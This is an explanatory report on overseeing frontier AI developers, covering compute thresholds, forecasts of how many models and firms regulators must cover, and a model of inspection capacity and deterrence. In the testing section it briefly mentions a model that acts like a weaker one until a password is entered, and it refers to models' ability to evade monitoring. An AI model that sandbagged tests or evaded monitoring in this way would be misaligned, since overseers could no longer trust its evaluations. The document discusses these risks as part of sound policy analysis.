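# Overseeing and Coordinating a Growing Number of AI Developers

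## The developers, the regulators and the standards they might share

AI governance is the mix of laws, voluntary commitments and outside checks meant to keep AI from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns developers, the organisations that train an AI model or substantially modify one. If a bank puts OpenAI's chatbot on its website, OpenAI is the developer and the bank is only a user. The strictest rules and proposals mostly concern frontier developers, whose models are among the most capable available at the time. The reasoning is that only very capable models could help a novice build a biological weapon or carry out a catastrophic cyberattack.

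As more organisations learn to build such models, two claims keep coming up. The first is that dozens of developers are harder to monitor than a few, because a regulator has a limited number of people who can test a model or read a safety report critically, and every further firm takes some of their time. The second is that coordinating on safety standards gets harder as the number of developers grows, because more firms have to agree and each has more rivals to distrust. Either claim could hold without the other, though people easily confuse them. For example, a well-funded regulator could examine forty firms that share no standards, and firms could adopt the same safety test even if nobody checked the results.

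It takes more work to monitor and coordinate forty firms than four, but the results are not necessarily worse. Whether each firm gets worse scrutiny as the number grows depends on whether the regulator's staff grows too. Similarly, talks among many firms may take more effort in total and still succeed, or they may fail outright.

### From training run to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, divides a developer's work into six stages. First, developers collect and clean training data. In pre-training, they run vast amounts of text, images or audio through the model to give it broad knowledge, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they prepare the model for use, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, and they alternate between this and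 testing until they are satisfied with the results. They then build the model into a system with a chat window, web access and filters, as with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Next, they deploy the system, either to customers or only to their own staff. After deployment, they continue to monitor and update it.

Outsiders can check on a model's development at several points, starting with the paperwork, especially the record of training compute. This is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, compares measuring it to counting how often the beads move on an abacus. The standard method, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, is to add up the operations in pre-training and post-training. Google's Gemini Ultra, probably the largest model in the world in mid-2024, took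 about 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), according to an estimate in *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for government approval of AI models.

A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which legal duties such as reporting and safety evaluations begin, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) explains. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. Compute appeals to regulators because developers can estimate it before training starts, and because very large training runs are hard to hide when few data centres can host them. But it is only a proxy for risk. Some models trained with little compute may be risky and some trained with a great deal may be harmless, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Better algorithms also keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires.

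The next chance for outside scrutiny comes after a developer finishes a model and before it releases it, when outside experts can try to draw out dangerous behaviour. They can start earlier by testing "checkpoints", the intermediate versions that developers save during training. These tests miss things. As Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) warned in *Frontier AI Regulation*, people keep finding new abilities in a model after its release, by giving it tools or retraining it on new data. A firm might also cheat. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cut emissions only during laboratory tests, and *Certified Safe* describes an AI counterpart, a model that imitates a weaker one until someone enters a password. An audit is broader than a test because the auditor checks a developer's conduct against a set of rules. For instance, inspectors might visit a large data centre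 to make sure nobody is running an unreported training job there.

After release, outsiders learn a good deal from what goes wrong. An incident report is a developer's notice to an authority about a harmful or dangerous event. According to Sexton, two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require these reports. A regulator has little to do until a report arrives, but reports come only after the event, and the developer has to notice the event and admit it.

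Internal use is the hardest part for outsiders to see. A developer can use a model for its own coding and research long before customers get access, or without ever selling it. *Certified Safe* treats secret training as a minor worry and secret internal deployment as a serious one, because copying a finished model leaves far less of a trace than training it. Anthropic acknowledges in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world can't see what happens inside AI companies. It plans to bring in embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing access much like an employee's.

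An evaluator with good access to a developer may still be unable to publish much of its evidence, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates. METR, a non-profit evaluator, had a high level of access and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. A company without rivals would not have had that reason. It is less clear whether ten rivals lead to more secrecy than two.

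Oversight is usually meant to find out whether a developer meets a safety standard, which is a set of tests, safeguards or reporting duties. A shared safety standard applies to several developers at once. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recently proposed one, which Kaplan (2026) discusses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Each developer would adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before post-training. It would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a given milestone in understanding and monitoring its models' behaviour. Developers could adopt the limits one at a time, without a treaty or joint signing. Each would still want to know that the others had done so, and Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that companies rarely share data of this kind.

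### Developers, models and regulators

Arguments about "how many" often confuse the number of developers, the number of frontier models and the number of models above a compute threshold. The number of models can exceed the number of developers because a single developer can produce several models above 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. Sexton's May 2026 list has seven frontier models from seven developers, one each, but Sexton also cites a count of at least 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028.

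The amount of testing depends on the number of models, while the work of supervising and coordinating developers depends on the number of developers. Suppose that two developers release ten models each, or that ten developers release two each. Testers have twenty models to examine either way. But with ten developers, a regulator has to get to know ten security departments and learn to read ten sets of records, and a shared standard needs ten firms to accept it instead of two. A forecast of hundreds of models is therefore good evidence about the testing workload but fairly weak evidence that coordination will get harder.

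Regulators are counted separately from developers. The EU, California and New York each have rules for frontier developers, while bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models but are not regulators. If three authorities each examine the same seven developers, they carry out 21 examinations but cover only seven developers.

Developers are hard even to count, because anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Meta's LLaMA became open-weight by accident. In February 2023 Meta offered the parameters to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. The next month a Stanford team spent less than $600 retraining LLaMA on answers from an OpenAI model, in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT. Anderljung and colleagues, who recount the episode, note that later research suggests models trained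 this way don't match the larger model. But if anyone who substantially modifies a model counts as a developer, the Stanford team was one. No regulator could examine everyone able to modify a model for $600, so laws have to specify "covered developers", the ones to which a given rule applies, and they most commonly do so with compute thresholds.

### How the number of developers entered the debate

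The monitoring claim entered AI governance indirectly, through proposals that assumed a small industry. Anderljung and colleagues, 24 authors from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, argued that regulation of frontier models needs three building blocks. First, experts and governments have to set safety standards and keep revising them. Second, regulators need visibility into development through disclosure, compulsory reporting, audits and whistleblower protection. Third, there has to be a way to make developers comply, such as voluntary certification, fines from a supervisory authority or, most strictly, a licence that a developer must hold before deploying or even training a model. The coordination claim mainly concerns setting standards, while the monitoring claim mainly concerns visibility and compliance.

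The paper does worry about regulators' expertise. Without enough of it, a regulator depends on what the industry chooses to tell it, and may end up serving the firms it oversees. The number of firms gets much less attention, for a reason that Anderljung, Schuett and Trager made explicit in a summary with the same title. Frontier models would probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more in computing, so the rules would likely reach only a "handful of well-resourced companies" and put little or no burden on anyone else. (They also disclosed that some co-authors worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and called readers' suspicion of bias "healthy".)

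This is in tension with another part of the paper, where Anderljung and colleagues count proliferation among the problems that make frontier AI hard to regulate and observe that other groups commonly reproduce or improve on a new result within one to two years. A small industry and fast proliferation are compatible as long as regulators care only about the newest models, but not if an ability that was dangerous at the frontier is still dangerous two years later, when a follower has it. The paper allows that regulators might later extend the rules to training runs that are likely to produce known dangers without advancing the state of the art.

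*Certified Safe* proposes approval regulation, under which a firm can't sell a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has approved it on the evidence of safety tests. The US Federal Aviation Administration handles new aircraft designs this way. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would do the same for every model whose planned training exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP. The proposal grades the obstacles to this scheme as "shallow", "blurry" or "deep". One obstacle, "Many involved firms", is that the number of firms could be "so large as to defy manageability", a phrase from Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell.

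The paper fully accepts that more firms, and especially more sites and more varied designs, would make scrutiny of each project less reliable and worsen most of the other problems of enforcement and staffing. It does not measure this effect, and its account of the US Food and Drug Administration gives some reason for doubt. The agency's medical safety work covers around 30,000 products and 40,000 facilities, and industry fees supply slightly more than half of the budget for that work. A regulator funded this way can increase its budget as the industry grows. Expert staff may be harder to find, since only about 5% of people with AI doctorates work in US government.

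Even so, *Certified Safe* rates the problem as shallow, because training a single frontier model might cost $1 billion by 2027 and $10 billion by 2032, which would keep the industry small. The same assumption helps explain why the proposal doesn't treat recruiting experts as a bigger problem, since a small number of firms would submit few applications at any one time.

The next passage, graded "deep", weakens the case by describing today's frontier models as "tomorrow's lightweights". Better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, and better chips double the computing a dollar buys roughly every two years. From 2024 to 2028, that makes six halvings and two doublings, which together reduce the cost by a factor of 256 (64 × 4). A model that cost $150 million in 2024 would then cost about $600,000, roughly in line with the $1 million that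 *Certified Safe* gives for 2028.

But the proposal does not distinguish between the two trends, which affect a regulator differently. Cheaper chips bring more firms over a fixed threshold, though not very many, because on the chip trend alone 10²⁶ operations would still cost nearly $40 million in 2028. Better algorithms let firms build equally capable models without reaching the threshold, so those firms add nothing to the regulator's workload. If the regulator lowered the threshold to cover them, the list of covered developers could grow very fast.

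Something like this had begun to happen by the end of 2026, even among leading developers. IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, had disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models, and added that Anthropic had been recommending 10²⁵ since June. Based on the cost figures in *Certified Safe*, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $75 million in 2026, far less than $1 billion.

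Having $75 million may not be enough to join the frontier. That sum leaves out salaries and failed experiments, and "most" Claude models may not include the largest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. It also describes a cheaper route, distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, but this can't advance the frontier by itself because the stronger model must already exist. McCandlish also thinks that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, which suggests that know-how could limit the number of frontier developers even where compute doesn't. *Certified Safe* called a crowd of firms a shallow problem because it expected training costs to prevent one, and it is unclear whether they still do.

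## How many developers a safety rule covers

By mid-2025, at least twelve organisations had trained a model with 10²⁵ operations or more, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The count comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that found 33 such models by searching recent releases, leaderboards and popular downloads. Seven of the organisations are American (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Inflection), three are Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu), one is French (Mistral) and one is Saudi (the oil company Aramco). At least three (Meta, Mistral and Nvidia) published the weights of a model on the list. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the 33 models, and no other developer has more than two.

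Sexton's list of frontier models from May 2026 has only seven developers. This doesn't mean the industry shrank, because Epoch's list keeps every developer that has ever passed 10²⁵ FLOP, including those that have since fallen behind. Inflection, for example, passed it in 2023 and stays on the list, although Microsoft hired most of its staff the next year. A law that covers anyone who has ever trained a large enough model accumulates developers in the same way, unlike a law that covers only those currently at the frontier.

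Both lists also depend on guesswork, because many developers don't publish how much compute they use. Epoch labels ten of its 33 estimates "speculative" and names 22 more models that might belong on the list. Where it lacks details, it often infers a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Its estimate for Gemini Ultra is 5 × 10²⁵, five times the rough figure in *Certified Safe*. A regulator that can demand the real numbers would make a more accurate list, but it would first have to identify which developers to ask.

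### Forecasting the number of models

To forecast how many models will pass a threshold, Kumar and Manning start with the total computing the world will use for AI and work down to individual models. They estimate that this total grows about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of two growth rates. Training compute in Epoch's database grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023, while an analysis of chip supply gave 3.4-fold, based on more chips, better chips and a rising share of chips used for AI. Kumar and Manning gave the lower rate three times the weight of the higher one, a choice they admit is subjective.

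Next they assume that training models for release takes 40% of the total in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to experiments and to running finished models.

They then need the size of the year's largest training run, which they express as a percentage of all the compute used to train released models that year. They call this percentage the "largest model share". GPT-3 had a share of 46% in 2020, and Google's Minerva had 15% in 2022. For future years, they draw the share at random, mostly between 5% and 50%.

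They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In past years, models within a factor of ten of the largest received about 90% of it, and models in the next size band down received about 9%. The program picks models at random within each band until they use up the band's share of compute, and then counts those above the threshold. Kumar and Manning repeat this process 1,000 times with different random draws to get a range instead of a single number.

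In 2023, for example, the released models in the database used about 1.35 × 10²⁶ operations in total, and Gemini Ultra, the largest, used 5 × 10²⁵, or 37%. The models that used at least a tenth as many operations as Gemini Ultra, including Gemini Ultra itself, used about 1.22 × 10²⁶ between them. That is enough for two models as large as Gemini Ultra or 24 models a tenth as large, and there were actually 11 models in this range.

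The method projects a median of 165 models above 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028 (90% interval: 103 to 306) and a median of 81 above 10²⁶ (90% interval: 45 to 148). Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold that covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. The median number of models it covers stays at 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028, though the interval runs from about 6 to 35.

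The moving threshold cuts the number of new models covered in 2028 from 48 to 15, or to about a third, which is a large reduction in a regulator's work. The 48 is the rise in the median total above 10²⁵ between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028. Comparing the 15 with the full total of 165 would suggest an elevenfold reduction, but the 165 is a running total that includes models from 2023, while the 15 counts only one year's releases.

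The forecast is much less informative about the number of developers. If the largest run takes 50% of the year's training compute, at most two developers can train at that scale, because two such runs would use all of it. If it takes 5%, there is room for twenty. These are upper limits, since one rich developer could carry out several of the runs. Kumar and Manning expected more developers to reach the largest scale, citing newcomers such as xAI, Inflection and Mistral, so they made low shares more likely in their random draws. The middle value is about 16%, which leaves room for six developers. Citing their forecast as evidence that the frontier is getting more crowded would be circular, because they assumed that it would.

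They tested the method on past years, and their intervals for 2020 to 2023 contained every actual count. The test was fairly easy because they had fitted the model to data from the same years and the intervals were wide. For AI models above 10²³ operations in 2023, for example, the interval was 36 to 128 and the actual count was 54.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) works in the other direction, starting with how much money developers will invest in the largest training run. It calculates how much compute that money buys, then estimates how many other models will come close. The median projection is about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Kumar and Manning's median for the end of 2026 is 24, with an interval of 12 to 38. The two forecasts agree well, but their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they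 didn't draw on the same database.

Epoch also gives two more extreme scenarios. In the "conservative" one, about 10 models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027. Investment levels off, only one or two developers keep spending at the highest level, and three models a year come within a factor of ten of the largest run. In the "aggressive" one, about 80 models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027, and more than 50 come within a factor of ten of the largest run in 2030. The forecasters again had to assume how many firms can keep up with the highest spending.

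So far the forecasts for the lower threshold look about right. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was 45 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2025, and Epoch had already found 33 by the middle of that year. There is more doubt about the higher threshold. Only two models on Epoch's list have estimates above 10²⁶, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and Epoch calls the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative.

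### Frontier models below the threshold

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is a reason to expect fewer models above that line than the forecasts imply. Kaplan attributed the low figure to fast algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The figure includes post-training, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Developers now spend heavily on post-training, so a figure that left it out could have been much too low.

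Anthropic is only one company, and other developers may need more compute for the same results. But its models are among the most important for a frontier rule to cover, and outsiders had overestimated the compute used to train at least some of them. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, had guessed that Anthropic first trained its Opus 4 series with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Nesov now thinks several later Opus models were probably trained with fewer than 10²⁶.

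California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well be above that threshold. If they are, SB 53 covers Anthropic, but any duty attached to a particular frontier model doesn't apply to Anthropic's smaller models, even the very capable ones. The law wouldn't cover a rival that had trained only smaller models like these, and a regulator counting covered developers wouldn't notice the omission.

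Kaplan's data also show why another single measure would not easily fix the problem. The Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than its o3 but scored worse on the index, with 137 against 149. The companies measure loss on different data, so comparisons are more reliable within a company than between them. Kaplan would rather look at what the finished model can do, how well it can evade monitoring and how much of the work of building new AI it does itself. But a law could hardly use such tests alone to decide whom it covers, since someone would have to test a developer's model to find out whether the developer had to submit to testing. Compute is therefore likely to remain a first filter.

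The obvious fix is to lower the threshold, and Anthropic now recommends 10²⁵ FLOPs. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this is about 100 times below the level of leading models, roughly 10²⁷, and would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). In October, Sacks had written that a draft bill with this threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

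Sacks is partly right. At a tenth of the cost of 10²⁶, a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $7.5 million in 2026, which many start-ups could raise. But most start-ups have no reason to train a model that large from scratch when they can pay for access to a better one or adapt an open-weight model. And if some frontier models really take less than 10²⁶ operations to train, they use less than ten times as many as 10²⁵, not 100 times as many.

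Better algorithms also let followers catch up with less compute. Nesov supposes that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that improvements have since cut that to a third. A follower with the same know-how could then build an equally capable model with 10²⁶ operations, which is California's threshold, and one more improvement would bring the compute needed below it. The leaders can use the same improvements to move further ahead, so the follower doesn't necessarily become a frontier developer, but it adds to the number of developers with a model that regulators considered worth watching a year earlier.

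A safety rule might not reach developers that nobody knows of. Some proposals for international agreements would let researchers publish better algorithms freely, on the grounds that inspectors could watch every computing cluster big enough to use them dangerously. Inspectors would have to watch more clusters as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls.

### Firms that modify other developers' models

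Open-weight models let a firm skip most of the cost of training. Whether that firm legally counts as a developer depends on whose compute the law counts. SB 53 measures a model's compute by adding any later fine-tuning or other material changes to the original training run, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A fine-tuned version of a model above 10²⁶ operations therefore appears to be a frontier model too, but the firm that fine-tuned it is not necessarily a frontier developer. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. On a plain reading, a firm that downloads a huge model and fine-tunes it with little compute is not covered, even if it strips out the safeguards.

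Kumar and Manning warn that the EU's AI Act might apply to companies that modify a model as well as to its original developer. Their forecast leaves these companies out. In 2025, Epoch expected the Act to exclude fine-tuned versions unless they "significantly modify" the risk.

This choice can change the number of developers without changing the number of models. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its R1 model by further training its own V3, and Epoch's projection counts the two as one model. If another company had made R1 from V3, the projection would still count one model, but a regulator might have to deal with two developers.

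A law can also put duties on firms that aren't developers. California's failed bill SB 1047 covered auditors and companies that supply computing power, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes, whereas SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover only developers. A cloud company might notice a customer modifying a dangerous model when a regulator wouldn't, but covering cloud companies would give the regulator more firms to supervise.

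### Five rules applied to ten developers

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) say that which companies to cover is one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Lawmakers can choose companies by their compute, revenue or spending on AI. The ten developers below are invented, but several resemble real ones.

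| Developer | Largest training run (FLOP) | Yearly revenue | Yearly spending on AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, market leader | 5 × 10²⁶ | $40 billion | $20 billion |
| B, close rival | 3 × 10²⁶ | $15 billion | $9 billion |
| C, technology conglomerate | 2 × 10²⁶ | $300 billion | $12 billion |
| D, start-up with no product yet | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | $100 million | $1.5 billion |
| E, as capable as B but more efficient | 8 × 10²⁵ | $6 billion | $4 billion |
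| F, open-weight developer | 6 × 10²⁵ | $400 million | $600 million |
| G, smaller developer | 2 × 10²⁵ | $200 million | $200 million |
| H, oil company with an AI team | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | $50 billion | $300 million |
| I, start-up that distils others' models | 4 × 10²⁴ | $30 million | $50 million |
| J, firm that modifies F's model | 10²³ | $10 million | $5 million |

Two of the five rules use a fixed compute threshold, and another uses a threshold at a tenth of the largest run. The revenue rule follows SB 53's definition of a "large frontier developer", which needs a model above 10²⁶ and more than $500 million in revenue. The spending rule comes from SB 27, a bill introduced in California in December 2026. As Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27*, it applies to developers that spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and have trained at least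 one model above 10²⁵. (They support the bill and advised one of its sponsors.)

| Rule | Covered now | If every run is ten times larger | If every run is ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁶ | 4 (A–D) | 8 (A–H) | 0 |
| Above 10²⁵ | 8 (A–H) | 9 (A–I) | 4 (A–D) |
| At least a tenth of the largest run | 6 (A–F) | 6 (A–F) | 6 (A–F) |
| Above 10²⁶ and over $500 million revenue | 3 (A–C) | 5 (A–C, E, H) | 0 |
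| Above 10²⁵ and over $1 billion spending | 5 (A–E) | 5 (A–E) | 4 (A–D) |

A regulator could have three developers to oversee or eight in the same industry. The last two columns keep revenue and spending fixed and change only the compute. At the rates given in *Certified Safe*, cheaper chips would make every run ten times larger on the same budget in about seven years, while better algorithms would make every run ten times smaller in a little over two, without making the models less capable. Both happen together, and developers spend some of the savings on more capable models, so a legislature that sets a fixed threshold can't be sure whether it will cover too many developers or too few. To address this, SB 53 has the Department of Technology review developments every year, but that helps only if lawmakers act on the results.

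The moving threshold looks stable in the table because every developer's compute changes by the same factor. If only A trained a model ten times larger, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10²⁶ and the rule would no longer cover B, C, D, E and F, although their models would be as dangerous as before. Kumar and Manning say that the case for a moving threshold depends on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier. For biological weapons, at least, absolute compute seems to matter more. To set a moving threshold, the regulator would also need to know the size of A's largest training run, which A may prefer to keep secret.

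A regulator could measure distance from the frontier by model capability instead of compute, which would handle efficient developers like E better. Epoch AI's general index of model capabilities could be a starting point, but its scores are inexact. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a confidence interval from about 152 to 158. Developers near the cut-off would therefore have grounds to dispute which side they fall on.

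Revenue is easy to check but is a poor indicator of danger. D has one of the four largest models but hardly any sales, so the revenue rule doesn't cover it. SB 53 would still cover D as an ordinary frontier developer, with lighter duties. If training runs grow, the revenue rule would cover H, whose revenue comes from oil.

Spending on AI research is a better guide to which companies are trying to reach the frontier, and it identifies E, which the 10²⁶ threshold misses. Spending is also a suitable basis for rules about a company's overall conduct, such as its security or its internal use of models, because these don't depend on the size of any one model. The main difficulty is accounting, because C would have to separate its spending on frontier research from its spending on other AI work, and would have a reason to define frontier research narrowly.

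SB 27 also keeps a compute test, so E drops out in the last column. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. It covers anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. It would still cover E, but its spending thresholds are so low that it would probably cover G and H today as well.

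None of these rules covers I or J. J is the harder case because J and thousands of others can remove the safeguards from F's model for very little money, and the model may be dangerous without them. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". Taken literally, that would cover all ten developers in the table and any company that retrains an open-weight model for a few hundred dollars.

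## What happens when a fixed inspection staff covers more developers

When a law covers more developers but the regulator hires no more staff, each developer gets less scrutiny. It is less clear whether developers will then behave worse, or how many developers it would take. A simple inspection model gives an answer for a hypothetical regulator, and studies of banks and factories help in judging how far to trust that answer.

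### Coverage and deterrence

Suppose that a regulator has B staff-days a year for reviews and that a thorough review of one model takes c staff-days. There are N developers, and each releases r models a year. The regulator can carry out B/c reviews, while the developers release N × r models. Coverage, the share of releases that the regulator actually examines, is therefore

q = min(1, B/(cNr)),

where the "min" keeps coverage from going above 100%.

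Before each release, a developer can take a precaution, such as another month of safety tests, or skip it and gain g. The regulator reviews each release with probability q, and developers don't know in advance which ones it will pick. If it reviews a release for which the developer skipped the precaution, it finds the violation with probability d and imposes a penalty F. The expected penalty for skipping is therefore q × d × F, and in the model the developer takes the precaution if this is at least g.

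In this illustrative example, the regulator has 2,000 staff-days a year, or eight or nine full-time inspectors. Each review takes 100 staff-days, so the regulator can do 20 a year. Each developer releases two models a year. A review finds 80% of violations, and the penalty is four times what the developer gains by skipping the precaution.

| Developers | Releases a year | Coverage | Expected penalty | Do they comply? |
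|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 100% | 3.2g | Yes |
| 20 | 40 | 50% | 1.6g | Yes |
| 32 | 64 | 31% | 1.0g | Yes, just |
| 33 | 66 | 30% | 0.97g | No |
| 40 | 80 | 25% | 0.8g | No |

Coverage starts to fall with the eleventh developer, but all developers keep complying until the 33rd arrives, when they all stop at once. Anyone who judged the regulator by its compliance figures at 30 developers would think it had plenty of staff.

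Reviews also catch honest mistakes, which no penalty deters, but the share they catch starts to fall much earlier as the number of developers grows. The regulator finds 80% of the mistakes with 10 developers and only 25% with 32.

The regulator can deter at most BdF/(crg) developers, which is 32 in the example. To deter 40, it would need to raise one term in the numerator by 25%, which would mean 2,500 staff-days, a penalty of 5g, or reviews that find every violation. It could instead cut each review to 80 days, but a shorter review would probably find fewer violations. If it found only 64% of them, the limit would still be 32.

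The sudden collapse depends on the assumption that all developers gain equally from skipping the precaution. If their gains are instead spread evenly between half the average and one and a half times the average, the first developer stops complying when there are about 22 developers. Half still comply when there are 32, and 30% when there are 40. Real developers surely differ at least this much, so compliance seems more likely to decline gradually than to collapse suddenly.

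Under the approval regulation that *Certified Safe* proposes, no model can go on sale before its review, so a staff shortage would produce a queue instead of missed violations. Forty developers would submit 80 models a year to a regulator that can review 20, so the backlog would grow by 60 a year. Developers would then press for a deadline on reviews. The US drug law of 1938 gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to deny an unsafe drug. If a product can go on sale once the deadline passes, an overworked regulator would again miss violations.

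### When violations use up the inspectors' time

The discussion so far has assumed that punishing violators takes no staff time. In practice, the regulator's staff have to gather evidence, answer the developer's lawyers and check that the problem is gone. *Certified Safe* recounts an extreme case from 1937, when a US company sold a liquid medicine that contained a chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The Food and Drug Administration sent out nearly all of its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the shipments, so it can't have had many people left to inspect anything else during the search.

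Suppose that each violation the regulator finds takes another 125 staff-days to pursue. A review finds 80% of violations, so reviewing a release that breaks the rules takes 200 staff-days on average instead of 100. If all developers comply, the regulator can still do 20 reviews a year, but if all of them violate, it can do only 10.

With the same 20 developers, staff and rules, either full compliance or full violation can last. If all the developers comply, coverage is 50% and the expected penalty is 1.6g, so they keep complying. If they all violate the rules, coverage falls to 25% and the expected penalty to 0.8g, so they keep violating them.

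In this version of the example, an industry of up to 16 developers returns to compliance after any lapse. With 17 to 32 developers, either compliance or violation can sustain itself, and with more than 32, only violation can. The margin for error shrinks well before that limit. With 20 developers, violating starts to pay only once more than 24 of the year's 40 releases are in violation. With 30 developers, it starts to pay once just over 4 of 60 are. Even if both industries had perfect records, a handful of violations in the same year could end compliance in the larger one.

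Mark Kleiman and Beau Kilmer analysed this trap in a 2009 paper on deterrence. Kleiman gave a two-person version in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Al and Bob can each obey a rule, which costs $10, or break it and risk a $15 penalty, but the authorities can punish only one person per round. Al chooses first. If both break the rule, each has a 50% chance of punishment and expects to lose $7.50, less than the cost of obeying. Al can work out that if he breaks the rule, Bob will too, so both break it. If the authorities could punish two people, both would obey and the authorities would never have to punish anyone.

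Kleiman's remedy needs no extra capacity. The authorities announce that they will punish Al if both men break the rule. Al then obeys, so Bob is certain to be punished if he breaks it, and he obeys too. In theory this works for any number of people, because nobody wants to be the first violator. Kleiman cites a probation programme and a drug crackdown as evidence that it can work in practice. *When Brute Force Fails*, a research report to the US Justice Department, also recommends concentrating enforcement and telling offenders about it directly.

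An AI regulator could use the method, though with less success. The authorities in Kleiman's example see every violation and lack only the means to punish them all, whereas the AI regulator has to spend 100 staff-days to find out whether there is a violation. If all 20 developers are violating, it can concentrate on 16 of them and review their releases often enough to make violating unprofitable. Once those 16 comply, it has time for the other four. A temporary increase to 2,500 staff-days would also bring all 20 into compliance. But if there are 40 developers, the regulator can bring only 32 into compliance, because even compliant developers need an occasional review to keep them compliant. It would have to leave the other eight unreviewed, which is better than having all 40 violate but would be hard to justify to the 32.

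Honest mistakes can also start a collapse in compliance, since they take up staff time just as deliberate violations do. Nyborg and Telle (2003), in *The Role of Warnings in Regulation*, modelled a regulator that pays for prosecutions out of a limited budget, so its threats are credible only while violators are few. They found that warnings make an accidental collapse much less likely, because the regulator doesn't prosecute a firm that stops when told to. Warnings would suit an AI developer that files a report late, but they wouldn't help much with one that releases an unsafe open-weight model, because people will already have downloaded it by the time the warning arrives.

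### Costs that grow with each developer

In the model, every review takes 100 staff-days, however many the regulator does, but some of the work only has to be done once. A test of whether an AI model can help someone make a biological weapon should work, with some adaptation, on any developer's model. The regulator still has to get to know each developer, arrange secure access and run the tests separately.

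Suppose that maintaining the shared tests takes 400 staff-days a year, getting to know each developer takes 40, and each review then takes 60. Ten developers with two releases each need 2,000 staff-days, as before, but 40 developers need 6,800 instead of 8,000, a saving of only 15%. If the shared tests take 1,200 days, each developer 20 and each review 30, ten developers still need 2,000 days but 40 need only 4,400. So four times as many developers could require 3.4 times the staff or 2.2 times, depending on how much of the work is common to all of them.

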